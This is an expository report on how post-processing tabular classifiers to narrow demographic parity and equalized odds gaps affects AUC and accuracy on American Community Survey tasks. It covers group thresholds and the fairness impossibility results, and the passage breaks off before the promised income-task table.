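# The AUC cost of post-processing classifiers for demographic parity and equalized odds on census data

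## What AUC, demographic parity and equalized odds measure

A classifier is a rule, learned from past records, for predicting a yes-or-no fact about a person, such as whether she has a job or whether her income is above a threshold. Lenders use these predictions to decide whom to approve, and hospitals use them to decide whom to treat. A classifier can be right most of the time and still select one demographic group far more often than another, or make more mistakes about one group. Post-processing tries to correct this by changing the trained classifier's scores or decisions without retraining it, but the changed output may predict less well. Researchers have measured this loss on prediction tasks built from the American Community Survey (ACS), a yearly US Census Bureau survey. Some report it as a loss in accuracy and others as a loss in AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks people.

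### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Most classifiers give each person a score between 0 and 1 rather than a direct yes or no. Users read the score as the estimated chance of a positive label. The label is the true answer, and "positive" means yes. The textbook chapter *Classification* defines the ideal score as the actual share of positives among people with the same recorded features. A learned score approximates this ideal.

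A threshold turns scores into decisions. People who score above it receive a positive decision, and everyone else receives a negative one. If wrong positive and wrong negative decisions are equally harmful, the best threshold on the ideal score is 0.5, which makes the fewest errors. If wrong positive decisions are more harmful, the threshold should be higher. Accuracy is the share of decisions that are correct at the chosen threshold. Two other rates separate the two kinds of mistake. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with a positive label who receive a positive decision, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with a negative label who receive one.

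For example, a classifier might score three positives 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negatives 0.6 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 selects the positives at 0.9 and 0.7 and the negative at 0.6, so the TPR is 2/3 and the FPR is 1/2. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 also selects the positive at 0.4, which raises the TPR to 1 and leaves the FPR unchanged. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. It starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that nobody is selected, and ends at (1, 1), where everybody is. If a score carries no information about the label, its curve follows the diagonal, because each threshold selects the same share of positives as of negatives.

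### AUC as a share of correctly ordered pairs

AUC is the area under the ROC curve. It is also a probability, and this reading is much easier to work with. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, writes it as follows for a randomly chosen positive and a randomly chosen negative:

AUC = P(positive scores higher) + ½ · P(the two scores are equal)

The five people above make 3 × 2 = 6 such pairs. The positives at 0.9 and 0.7 outscore both negatives, which makes four correct pairs. The positive at 0.4 outscores the negative at 0.2 but not the one at 0.6. Five of the six pairs are correct, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.833. The area under the ROC curve is the same, because the curve has height 2/3 over the left half of the plot and height 1 over the right half, and ½ · 2/3 + ½ · 1 = 5/6. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and an AUC of 1 means that every positive outscores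 every negative.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores and their ties. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, calculate it by averaging the share of negatives that each positive outscores, with half credit for ties (here 1, 1 and ½, which again average 5/6). Halving all five scores leaves the AUC at 0.833 but lowers accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 from 60% to 40%, because no score now passes the threshold. Since the two measures can diverge sharply, a finding about one does not carry over to the other.

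Several post-processing methods create ties, which can lower the AUC. If a method rounds scores of 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.65, a correctly ordered pair becomes a tie and the AUC falls from 0.833 to 0.75. Yes-or-no decisions are the extreme case, since they are scores with only two values. For the decisions at threshold 0.5, the AUC is ½ · (1 + TPR − FPR) = 0.583. Comparing the AUC of a base model's scores (the base model is the trained classifier before any adjustment) with the AUC of final decisions would therefore show a large loss even without a fairness adjustment.

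AUC also is not tied to a particular threshold. Baranovski shows that AUC minus one half equals the average of TPR − FPR over all the shares of the population that a decision maker might select, with every share weighted equally. For an agency that only acts on the top 10%, AUC therefore mostly reflects decisions it will never make.

### Two gaps between groups

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the share of people who receive a positive decision. The equalized odds gap compares people who have the same label. For groups A and B at one threshold:

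Demographic parity gap = | share selected in A − share selected in B |

Equalized odds gap = the larger of | TPR in A − TPR in B | and | FPR in A − FPR in B |

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds, which requires that decisions not depend on group among people with the same true label. This report measures the size of a violation as the larger of two differences between groups, the difference in true positive rate and the difference in false positive rate, following *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023). When there are more than two groups, it uses the largest gap between any two.

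The counts below are invented, for a classifier at a single threshold.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 200 |
| Positive labels | 100 | 50 |
| Positives selected | 80 | 32 |
| Negative labels | 100 | 150 |
| Negatives selected | 20 | 8 |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.053 |
| Share selected | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Positives among those selected | 0.80 | 0.80 |

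The demographic parity gap is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. The TPRs differ by 0.16 and the FPRs by 0.147, so the equalized odds gap is 0.16.

The base rate, the share of a group whose true label is positive, ties these quantities together:

Share selected = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, use this identity to show that the demographic parity gap can change while the classifier stays the same. If group B's base rate rises to 0.50 and its TPR and FPR don't change, the classifier selects 35% of group B instead of 20%, and the gap drops to about 0.15. The equalized odds gap stays the same because both of its parts are calculated only among people with a given label. A demographic parity gap measured in one place or year therefore depends partly on that population's base rates.

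The difference between the two gaps is clearest with a perfect classifier, which selects exactly the 100 positives in group A and the 50 in group B. Its TPR is 1 and its FPR is 0 in both groups, so it has no equalized odds gap. Its demographic parity gap is 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25, the difference in base rates. Closing that gap would require deliberate mistakes. At any common selection rate between 25% and 50%, the positives rejected in group A and the negatives selected in group B total 50, or one decision in eight. Hardt and his co-authors criticized demographic parity for this. They also objected that an employer could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the selection rates were equal.

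Critics also raise two objections to equalized odds. First, when base rates differ, the most accurate predictor will generally have different error rates in different groups, so equalizing those rates gives some group worse predictions than it could have had. Second, the criterion treats the recorded label as a fair account of who deserves what, but past injustice has shaped the label in many data sets. *Classification* accepts both points and answers the first by asking whom the mistakes harm. The math does not determine which gap an agency should narrow.

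### Predictive parity and the impossibility result

The last row of the table covers a third condition, predictive parity, which holds when people with the same score or decision have the same chance of a positive label in every group. It holds here despite two sizeable gaps between the groups, since 80% of those selected in both group A and group B are positives.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can be calibrated within each group and also have the same average for positives and the same average for negatives across groups only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found the same conflict between predictive parity and equal error rates for yes-or-no decisions. Neither result assumes demographic parity, and adding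 that condition would rule out even a perfect classifier when base rates differ.

Chouldechova's argument rests on one equation. Writing p for the base rate and PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of positives among those selected:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

If the PPV and TPR are both 0.80 in each group of the table, the FPR must be 0.20 in group A and 0.067 in group B, purely because the base rates p differ. If group B instead had group A's TPR of 0.80 and FPR of 0.20, there would be no equalized odds gap, but only 57% of those selected in group B would be positives, and the demographic parity gap would be 0.15. This gap equals the difference in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR, so a classifier with no equalized odds gap can satisfy demographic parity only if the base rates are equal or if its TPR equals its FPR, which would make it useless for distinguishing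 positives from negatives.

COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending, prompted this work. ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Since these rates differ, both sides could be right about the figures. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* points out that human judges face the same conflict, because the same arithmetic applies to their decisions.

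The results above concern conditions that hold exactly. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that nearly meeting all their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but this still leaves plenty of room to reduce large gaps. Practical methods therefore use a tolerance, which is the largest gap they may leave. In *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022) set a tolerance for demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at once, across the whole range of scores instead of at a single threshold.

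### Where post-processing fits

Practitioners can reduce the gaps by changing the data, the training or the output. Pre-processing changes the data, for instance by reweighting records or removing patterns that reveal the group. It leaves the training procedure unchanged, but Xian and Zhao (2024), in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, caution that cleaner training data do not in general guarantee a fair model. In-processing builds the fairness condition into the training. This can give the best predictions because the model is fitted under that condition, but it requires the raw data, control of the training pipeline and often a specialised optimiser. It can also be slow. In Cruz and Hardt's experiments on ACS data, one well-known in-processing method took about ten times as long to fit as the ordinary model it was built on.

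Post-processing takes a person's score from a finished model, usually their group, and sometimes a random draw, and returns a new decision or score. The model doesn't need retraining, and the same code works on any model that gives scores, from a logistic regression to a vendor's product whose workings are secret. An agency can also see how large the gaps between groups are before deciding whether to act on them. Hardt and his co-authors proved that if the starting score is ideal, post-processing it yields the best possible predictor that satisfies equalized odds.

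Real scores are not ideal, and researchers have constructed cases in which post-processing does worse than in-processing. Hsu and colleagues concede that post-processing tends to be less flexible in trading fairness against performance. The more common objection is that most versions need to know each person's group when making a decision and treat the same score differently depending on the group. Some newer methods, such as *CAFP* (2026), do not use the protected attribute when making predictions.

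Treating groups differently is also how post-processing affects the AUC. Applying the same increasing function to everyone's score leaves the order of every pair unchanged. Applying it to only one group preserves the order within that group but can reorder pairs with one person from each group. For example, if only the negative at 0.6 among the five people scored earlier belongs to group B, raising group B's scores by 0.15 moves that person to 0.75, above two of the three positives, and the AUC falls from 0.833 to 0.667. Lowering group B's scores by 0.25 moves the same person to 0.35, below all three positives, and the AUC rises to 1.

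The definitions alone do not determine how much AUC is lost to post-processing, or whether any is lost. The loss depends on how many pairs the adjustment reorders and whether the base model had ranked them correctly. A study has to measure the AUC of the base model's scores minus the AUC of the post-processed scores for the same people, and compare that difference with how much the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps have narrowed.

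## Choosing the census task, the sample and the groups

The measured loss in AUC depends on what the classifier predicts and whom it scores. Researchers make these choices before they adjust any scores, and the same method can lose a lot of AUC under one set of choices and almost none under another.

### From Adult to folktables

Until 2021, most fairness research on tabular data (data in rows and columns) relied on one file, Adult. It holds 48,842 records from a 1994 Census Bureau survey, and the task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000. Adult records only whether income is above that threshold. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) recovered the exact incomes by matching these records to the original survey, which let them change the threshold.

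The $50,000 cut-off is awkward for studying fairness. In 1994 it was at the 76th percentile of individual income in the US, but at the 88th percentile among Black people and the 89th among women. Because so few people in these two groups have a positive label, a model can classify most of them correctly by always predicting a negative one. A logistic regression trained on Adult was 85% accurate overall, 91% accurate for Black people and 93% accurate for women.

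Ding and colleagues then varied the cut-off from $6,000 to $72,000. At each value they trained a model made of five small decision trees, applied three fairness methods to it (one each from pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing), and tested the results on 13,755 people. The accuracy lost varied substantially with the cut-off, both when they aimed for demographic parity and when they equalized only the true positive rates. At high cut-offs there were so few positives that wide error margins made the methods hard to compare.

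Base rates explain much of this. Suppose a low income cut-off gives two groups base rates of 60% and 40%, and a high one gives them 12% and 8%. A perfect classifier has a demographic parity gap of 0.20 at the low cut-off and 0.04 at the high one, so closing the gap requires far fewer deliberate errors at the high cut-off. A "cost of fairness" measured on Adult therefore depends partly on where $50,000 fell in the 1994 income distribution. Ding and colleagues measured this cost as lost accuracy, not lost AUC.

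Ding and colleagues' replacement for the Adult dataset draws on the American Community Survey (ACS). Participation is mandatory, and the Census Bureau collects answers online, by mail, by telephone and in person. Each year it publishes the Public Use Microdata Sample, a set of individual records without names or addresses. The one-year file covers about 1% of the population. Before release, the bureau caps extreme values and fills in some missing answers. Ding and colleagues wrote folktables, a Python package that downloads these records and turns them into prediction tasks. Users can also define their own tasks, and changing the income cut-off takes one line of code, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Folktables* page.

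### The tasks

Ding and colleagues defined five tasks in their paper. The package also contains a health insurance task and a poverty task, and Hsu and colleagues used both in their AUC experiments. The row counts below are for the whole US in 2018.

| Task | Positive label | People included | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Civilian with a job, at work | Ages 17 to 89 | 2.32 million |
| Income | Personal income above $50,000 | Over 16, with some working hours and an income above $100 | 1.66 million |
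| Mobility | Same home as a year earlier | Ages 19 to 34 | 0.62 million |
| Health insurance | Insurance bought directly from an insurer | Everyone | Not reported |
| Poverty | Income below 2.5 times the poverty line | Everyone | Not reported |
| Public coverage | Public health insurance | Under 65, personal income below $30,000 | 1.14 million |
| Travel time | Commute longer than 20 minutes | Over 16, civilian, at work | 1.47 million |

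Several of these labels differ from what the task names suggest. The employment label is negative for someone who has a job but is on sick leave or holiday, and for everyone in the armed forces. The public coverage task selects people by personal income, so it includes people with no earnings of their own who live in wealthy households. The income task keeps Adult's $50,000 threshold so that the two datasets are comparable, but $50,000 in 1994 was equivalent to about $85,000 in 2018.

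In the mobility task, a positive label means that the person did not move. Reversing the labels, scores and decisions together would not change the AUC, the demographic parity gap or the equalized odds gap. The equalized odds gap would stay the same because the differences in true and false positive rates would swap. However, a study that reports only the difference in true positive rates would get a different number.

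Each task's filter matters as much as its label. Most Americans do not move in a given year, so Ding and colleagues restricted the mobility task to young adults to make the two labels more balanced. The public coverage filter excludes everyone aged 65 or over for a similar reason, since nearly all of them have Medicare. Without these filters, many cases would be easy to classify, and a model's AUC would mostly reflect how well it separates older people from younger ones.

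### State, nation and year

Ding and colleagues trained a separate model for each state on 2018 data and applied the same three fairness methods. The starting gap, its reduction and the loss in accuracy all varied by state. On the income task in Maine, equalizing true positive rates between white and Black people did not visibly change accuracy or the gap. The direction of the gap also depends on the task. Nationally, models selected white people more often on the mobility task and Black people more often on public coverage.

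An adjustment fitted in one state also doesn't work reliably in others. Ding and colleagues post-processed models in California, Texas, Indiana and New York, tested each in the other states, and found that both accuracy and the gaps between groups became unpredictable. An agency that adopts a model from elsewhere would therefore have to refit the adjustment on its own population.

Training on the whole nation gives more data, but the national gap between groups can differ from the gaps within states. Suppose a model selects 60% of group A and 40% of group B in one state, and the reverse in another state of the same size and make-up. The national gap is zero, although each state has a gap of 0.20. A method that narrows only the national gap can therefore leave both state gaps uncorrected.

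The survey year had a more regular effect. Ding and colleagues trained models on 2014 data and tested them on each later year up to 2018. On most tasks, accuracy fell while the gaps between groups stayed essentially constant. This pattern may not apply to the main AUC experiment, which used data from a more eventful year.

### The 2020 data

Hsu and colleagues used 2020 data for all their census experiments. The pandemic disrupted the survey that year, and respondents differed markedly from nonrespondents in characteristics such as income and education. The Census Bureau concluded that its usual corrections could not fix this, so it withheld its standard one-year estimates and released the 2020 file as experimental, with specially built weights. It advised users not to compare these estimates with those from other years or treat them as a replacement for the standard ones.

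Hsu and colleagues give the year but do not say whether they used this one-year file or the five-year file for 2016 to 2020, in which four ordinary years dilute the problem. The choice of file matters less for the AUC loss than for other figures, because they computed the AUC before and after post-processing on the same people, and a skewed sample affects both values. The size of the gaps and the base rates are more sensitive to the skew, and they partly determine how much adjustment the scores need. Repeating the experiment on 2018 or 2022 data would show how much the year matters.

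Using 2020 data is most likely to affect the travel time task, which gives a positive label to people who commute for more than 20 minutes. The survey records no commute for people who work from home, so they get a negative label. As home working spread in 2020, many office workers who had long commutes became negatives, so a model trained on that year's data partly predicts who could work from home.

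They compared two ways of solving their optimization problem on California, Oregon and Washington. For comparisons with other fairness methods, they added Nevada and Arizona on the mobility task and used 14 East Coast states on the poverty task. They explain that they had no particular reason for choosing these states beyond getting a large enough sample. Because results vary so much between states, their AUC losses are best read as figures for those regions.

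### Which groups, and how many people in each

Researchers can choose which groups to compare on each task. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) compares men with women, people on either side of age 25, and white with Black people. It tests a model that learns from many artificial tables in advance, then makes predictions on a new table without retraining. On the income task in Alabama, which method looked best depended on the attribute used to define the groups. The paper's model did especially well on equalized odds for gender, but an older in-processing method gave better trade-offs for age.

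Age is a demanding choice because few people under 25 earn more than $50,000, so base rates differ widely between age groups. If the groups are defined by race or sex, a base model built on the standard inputs already uses the group attribute, because all five tasks in the original paper include both as inputs. Dropping that attribute first would change the base model's AUC and its gaps, and so the baseline for measuring any loss.

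Hsu and colleagues name the group attribute for their two other datasets (sex for heart disease and ethnicity for COMPAS) but not for their census tasks, so readers cannot tell whether the researchers narrowed gaps between men and women or between races. They warn that a malicious user could pick favored groups to help and leave deserving ones worse off.

More groups make the task harder. The ACS race variable has nine codes, which form 36 pairs, while two groups form one. When a study reports the largest gap between any two groups, adding a group can raise that figure but never lower it. Hsu and colleagues wrote their constraints for two groups and explain that more groups require a constraint for every pair. They expect three or four groups in practice. Many researchers merge or drop small groups instead. For example, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations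 of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) combines race with Hispanic origin and merges the rare categories. Merging makes the estimates steadier but hides differences within the merged group.

The size of the smallest group limits what a study can detect. Kenfack and colleagues built 120 tasks from eight states, with between about 3,500 and 12,000 people in each, and held back a fifth of them for testing. Suppose a test set has 2,000 people and 2% of them are Black, which gives 40 Black people and 1,960 white people. If the model selects about half of each group, the standard error of the demographic parity gap is

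√(0.25/40 + 0.25/1960) ≈ 0.08

The 95% margin of error is then about 0.16 in either direction. Even if the true gap were zero, the measured gap would average about 0.06, because it is an absolute value and errors in either direction count as disparity. The most accurate models that Kenfack and colleagues tested had an average gap of 0.12. Averaging over 120 tasks cancels much of the random error, but not this upward bias. With 4,000 people in each group, the margin would shrink to about 0.02.

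Equalized odds needs even more data. If a quarter of the 40 Black people have a positive label, their true positive rate would be estimated from only ten people. Ding and colleagues warn in the documentation for their tasks that some states have very few people with particular characteristics, and that conclusions drawn from them may be highly inaccurate.

Sample size also limits how strict an adjustment can be. Hsu and colleagues advise choosing a tolerance for demographic parity above the sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for a group of N people. At their tolerance of 0.03, the smaller group should have roughly 1/0.03², or about 1,100, people at least. With fewer people, a method may lower AUC by removing differences that exist only in the training sample.

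### Survey weights

Each person in the ACS file has a weight, roughly the number of US residents that person represents. Weights vary because the Census Bureau samples some areas more heavily than others and some kinds of people respond less often. Adult has a similar column, which is easy to mistake for a personal characteristic. Several folktables tasks use the weight only to drop records with a weight below one, so each remaining row counts once unless the researcher adds the weights back.

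A weighted AUC counts each pair of a positive and a negative in proportion to the product of their weights. In the earlier example, three positives scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, two negatives scored 0.6 and 0.2, and the AUC was 0.833. If the negative at 0.6 represents three people and everyone else represents one, the pairs have a total weight of 12, the correctly ordered pairs have a weight of 9, and the AUC falls to 0.75. Weights can also change the gaps by changing the calculated share of each group that is selected.

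Leaving out the weights is reasonable when comparing methods on a fixed set of records, but not when making claims about the US population, for which Ding and colleagues say users must take the weights into account. Hsu and colleagues do not report using them. If their records came from the experimental one-year file, their results also lack the bureau's main correction for that year's missing responses.

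### Why the main AUC experiment left out employment

Hsu and colleagues used every predefined task except employment. Their method, MFOpt, sorts scores into bins and moves people between them. Every bin must contain at least one member of each group, but on the employment task some of their models produced bins with members of only one group.

An empty cell of this kind makes predictive parity undefined. If nobody from group B falls in a bin, group B's share of positives there is zero divided by zero and can't be compared with group A's. Demographic parity is also likely to fail, because one group has no chance of landing in that bin. Hsu and colleagues note that a user could ignore such bins, but they left the task out because explaining what fairness means in that case would have required a long technical discussion.

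Their results therefore provide no estimate of the AUC loss for employment, and an average over their six tasks can't be assumed to apply to it. Leaving out a task because the groups failed to overlap might also make the method look better than it is. When two groups have very different scores, bringing them together requires larger changes to the scores, which can reorder more pairs and lower AUC further.

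The state-level experiments of Ding and colleagues provide some evidence against this reading. The demographic parity gaps between white and Black people were mostly within 0.10 on the employment task, while some reached about 0.3 on mobility. The empty bins may have come from spreading a small group over 50 bins. Hsu and colleagues do not report how large the groups were or how often the problem occurred, so both explanations remain possible.

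Cruz and Hardt included employment in their accuracy experiments. Kenfack and colleagues also report AUC, and 24 of their 120 tasks are employment tasks. But they built fairness into the training of their model and averaged the AUC over all tasks, so their figures do not isolate the AUC lost to post-processing on employment either.

### Current use and relevance to real decisions

These tasks remain a standard test in 2026. Besides the work of Kenfack and colleagues, *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) used California's 2018 records to study income prediction. Its method adjusts numerical predictions, such as an income in dollars, to limit how much their distributions differ between groups. Predicting an amount avoids the arbitrary cut-off that distorted results on Adult, but AUC no longer applies directly because it needs positives and negatives.

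Continuing to use 2018 data makes studies easier to compare but doesn't make the tasks more realistic. Kenfack and colleagues motivate their work with a bank that predicts whether a client earns more than $50,000. A bank deciding on a loan mainly wants to know whether the client will repay it. The ACS doesn't record that, or what happens to people after a decision, such as whether a loan helped them or left them in debt.

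Pfohl and colleagues argue that fairness depends on how a policy that uses a model affects people, not just on the model itself. They also argue that unequal error rates alone don't prove a model is faulty, since the best possible predictor usually has them too. They tested their approach on the income and public coverage tasks in California. Adding each person's race and ethnicity as inputs improved public coverage predictions for nearly every group, but the gains on income were minor. The same gap can therefore have different causes on two tasks drawn from the same survey, and the same adjustment may correct a poorly fitted model on one task but override accurate predictions on the other.

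Ding and colleagues intended their tasks mainly for comparing algorithms and advise against relying on them alone for substantive research on inequality. They also warn that testing on data with few members of some groups can give the illusion of "checking a box" for fairness. An AUC loss on these tasks is therefore good evidence of how a method behaves on realistic demographic data, but an agency would still need to measure the loss on its own records and for the outcome it cares about.

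## Setting a separate decision threshold for each group

The simplest way to post-process a classifier is to leave its scores unchanged and give each group its own threshold. Hardt and colleagues worked out how to choose these thresholds for equalized odds. Their procedure needs labels to choose the thresholds but not to apply them.

### From ROC curves to group thresholds

The procedure begins with a separate ROC curve for each group. Equalized odds requires all groups to have the same true positive rate and false positive rate, so they must be at the same point on the plot. A single threshold per group usually can't achieve this, because moving a threshold changes both rates together. It works only where the curves meet, which may be only at the two ends, where the classifier selects nobody or everybody.

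Randomization lets a group reach points off its ROC curve. The agency picks two thresholds for the group, selects everyone above the higher one, rejects everyone below the lower one, and selects each person in between with a fixed probability. The group's expected true and false positive rates then fall on the straight line between the two thresholds' points on the curve. By varying the thresholds and the probability, the agency can reach any point between the curve and the diagonal. It can also reach points slightly above the curve wherever the curve dips inward, because a straight line across the dip lies above the curve.

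The pairs of rates that every group can reach are those under all the curves. The best pairs are on the upper edge of this region, which follows the lowest curve at each FPR. The last step is to choose the point on this edge that gives the fewest errors, or the lowest weighted sum of errors if one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

In the invented example from the first section, group A had a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20. Suppose the agency keeps group A's threshold unchanged and can choose between two lower thresholds for group B.

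| Rule for group B | Positives selected | Negatives selected | Accuracy, both groups | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 32 of 50 | 8 of 150 | 83.5% | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Middle threshold | 41 of 50 | 23 of 150 | 82.0% | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Coin flip between original and lowest | 40 of 50 | 30 of 150 | 80.0% | 0.15 | 0 |
| Lowest threshold | 48 of 50 | 52 of 150 | 76.5% | 0 | 0.16 |

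The coin flip decides the outcome for the 60 people in group B who score between the original and the lowest threshold. This gives group B exactly group A's expected rates and closes the equalized odds gap. But the middle threshold selects more positives and fewer negatives than the coin flip, so exact equality gives group B worse decisions than its scores allow. Exact equalized odds limits every group to the performance of the group whose scores separate positives from negatives least well, which here is group A.

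The procedure also works if an agency receives only yes-or-no decisions from a vendor, but the agency then has fewer options. It could keep all of group B's positive decisions and randomly approve about 15% of the group's rejected members. That would raise group B's FPR to 0.20, but its TPR would be only about 0.70. To close the gap with group A, the agency would also have to make group A's decisions worse.

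Hardt and colleagues also proved that a nearly ideal score gives a nearly optimal result. Let d be the largest difference between the learned and ideal scores in the share of people above any given threshold, measured separately for the positives and negatives in each group. The error rate is then at most 2√2 × d above the lowest that any predictor with equalized odds can achieve, or about 2.8 percentage points if d is 0.01. The theorem doesn't limit the loss compared with the base model, so that loss can still be large.

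### Demographic parity and the price of each condition

Demographic parity requires only that groups have equal selection rates. Lowering a group's threshold raises its selection rate from 0 to 1, so one threshold per group is enough to match the rates. Randomization is needed only if people have tied scores. Labels are needed only to choose the common selection rate that causes the fewest errors.

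In the example, the lowest threshold selects 100 of the 200 people in group B, the same proportion as in group A. This closes the demographic parity gap, but accuracy falls to 76.5% and the equalized odds gap returns to 0.16, with group B now having the higher rates. Closing the demographic parity gap might reduce accuracy less if group A's threshold were also raised.

Equal opportunity, a weaker condition from the same 2016 paper, equalizes only the true positive rate across groups, so it needs just one threshold per group.

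Hardt and colleagues compared how much profit a lender would keep under these conditions, using 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups. The label was whether a person avoided defaulting on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. They assumed that lending to someone who defaults costs the lender 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as turning away someone who would have repaid. The lender makes the most profit by choosing a separate threshold for each group with no fairness condition. A single threshold for everyone kept 99.3% of that profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%.

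These figures are for exact equality, and they measure profit rather than accuracy. Equalized odds cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the lender could no longer benefit from the scores being more accurate for white borrowers. Hardt and his co-authors see this as an advantage because the lender loses money when it predicts poorly for minority borrowers, so it has a reason to collect better data. However, they found that equalized odds made loans slightly harder to get for people in every group who would have repaid.

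### Choosing a tolerance

Allowing a small gap can be much cheaper than closing it completely. Cruz and Hardt showed how to find the best group thresholds for any tolerance r by solving a linear program, which is an optimization problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. The unknowns are each group's FPR and TPR. With p as the base rate of the whole population, the program is:

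Minimize (1 − p) × FPR + p × (1 − TPR)

subject to:

- each group's FPR and TPR being a point that the group can reach with its own thresholds and a coin
- | FPR in g − FPR in h | ≤ r for every pair of groups g and h
- | TPR in g − TPR in h | ≤ r for every pair of groups g and h

The FPR and TPR in the first line are population averages, with each group weighted by its share of all negatives for the FPR and of all positives for the TPR. The objective is the overall share of wrong decisions, and an agency can give either term more weight if one kind of mistake is worse. With finite data, the reachable points form a polygon, so the problem stays linear. Four groups give only eight unknowns, and a standard solver usually takes a few seconds.

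The same approach works for demographic parity. A group's selection rate is also linear in its TPR and FPR, so the program can limit differences in selection rates instead.

Setting the tolerance r to 0 gives the exact solution of Hardt and his co-authors. Setting it at or above the base model's own gap imposes no real constraint. Solving the program for many values in between traces a curve of the best accuracy available at each gap. Because the program is linear, each further reduction of the same size in r lowers accuracy on the fitting data by at least as much as the one before, so accuracy falls fastest over the last few hundredths of the gap.

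In the invented example, a tolerance of 0.05 allows the middle threshold, which gives 82.0% accuracy instead of 80.0% and needs no randomization. Cruz and Hardt illustrate a similar case, in which the same tolerance makes randomization unnecessary. Randomization matters to the people affected because it can lead to different decisions for two people with the same score and group.

### Testing group thresholds against more elaborate methods

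Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors distorted earlier comparisons between post-processing and methods that build fairness into training. Researchers usually required post-processing to close the gap between groups completely but let competing methods leave some gap, and they often compared methods built on base models of different quality. Many researchers had assumed that post-processing must be inferior because it is so simple.

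The linear program deals with the first error. For the second, Cruz and Hardt introduced "unprocessing". This takes a model trained for fairness and chooses the group thresholds that maximize its accuracy, with no limit on the gap. Suppose an ordinary model has an accuracy of 82% and a gap of 0.30, and a fairness-trained model has an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 0.05, so neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the fairness-trained model's accuracy only to 81%, the ordinary model has the better scores, and post-processing it to a gap of 0.05 should match or beat the fairness-trained model's original 80%.

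Cruz and Hardt tested this on five ACS tasks with 2018 data. The groups were the four largest racial categories: white, Black, Asian and "some other race alone". For each task, they trained 1,000 models on 60% of the records, used another 20% to choose the best model and its thresholds, and tested on the remaining 20%. The models came from 20 algorithms, 50 from each, with randomly chosen settings. The algorithms were four standard types of model (gradient boosting, random forests, neural networks and logistic regression), either alone or combined with one of five pre-processing or in-processing methods.

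They picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, regardless of its gap, and then post-processed it at tolerances 0.01 apart. On all five tasks, this model matched or beat every other model at every gap size, within 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Accuracy of the best model before narrowing the gap | Its equalized odds gap, four groups | Equalized odds gap, white and Black people only |
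|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 0.831 | Plotted only | Below 0.01 |
| Income | 0.821 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Public coverage | 0.808 | Plotted only | Below 0.1 |
| Mobility | 0.770 | Plotted only | Below 0.01 |
| Travel time | 0.713 | Plotted only | Below 0.1 |

The last column comes from a second set of 5,000 models, which Cruz and Hardt trained and tested only on white and Black people. They advise against using mobility and employment to compare fairness methods on these two groups, since ordinary models already have almost no gap between them. The main AUC experiment omitted employment, and this result partly makes up for that. Equalizing error rates between the two groups on that task would require very little adjustment, although demographic parity could require more.

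All five best models used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. On travel time, employment and mobility, the best model came from a pre-processing or in-processing method and ranked first only after unprocessing. Cruz and Hardt infer that these methods had found more accurate scores. This may be because some of them use far more computing time than ordinary training.

The result is strong evidence for tabular data with many records, but the comparison covers only methods with usable open-source code, and Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text. They also ran 1,000 models on a medical survey with 49,075 records, where post-processing again matched or beat the other methods, but the confidence intervals were much wider. They plotted the accuracy at each tolerance instead of tabulating it, so exact losses in accuracy have to come from another source.

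### Accuracy losses on the income task

Jiang and Dobriban (2025) provide such figures for the income task in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*. They trained a small neural network on 30% of the 2018 records, fitted each post-processing method on another 35% and tested on the remaining 35%. They repeated this with 50 random seeds and set the tolerance at 0.05. Their own method imposes demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity together. It finds the best reachable rates for each group, then combines group thresholds with random changes to some decisions.

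They compared it with the method of Xian and Zhao, which amounts to setting a separate threshold for each group when group membership is known, and with MFOpt, which moves people between score bins. The table shows averages over the seeds. The equalized odds column gives the larger of the average TPR and FPR differences, and the predictive parity column gives the largest difference in the share of positives among those selected.

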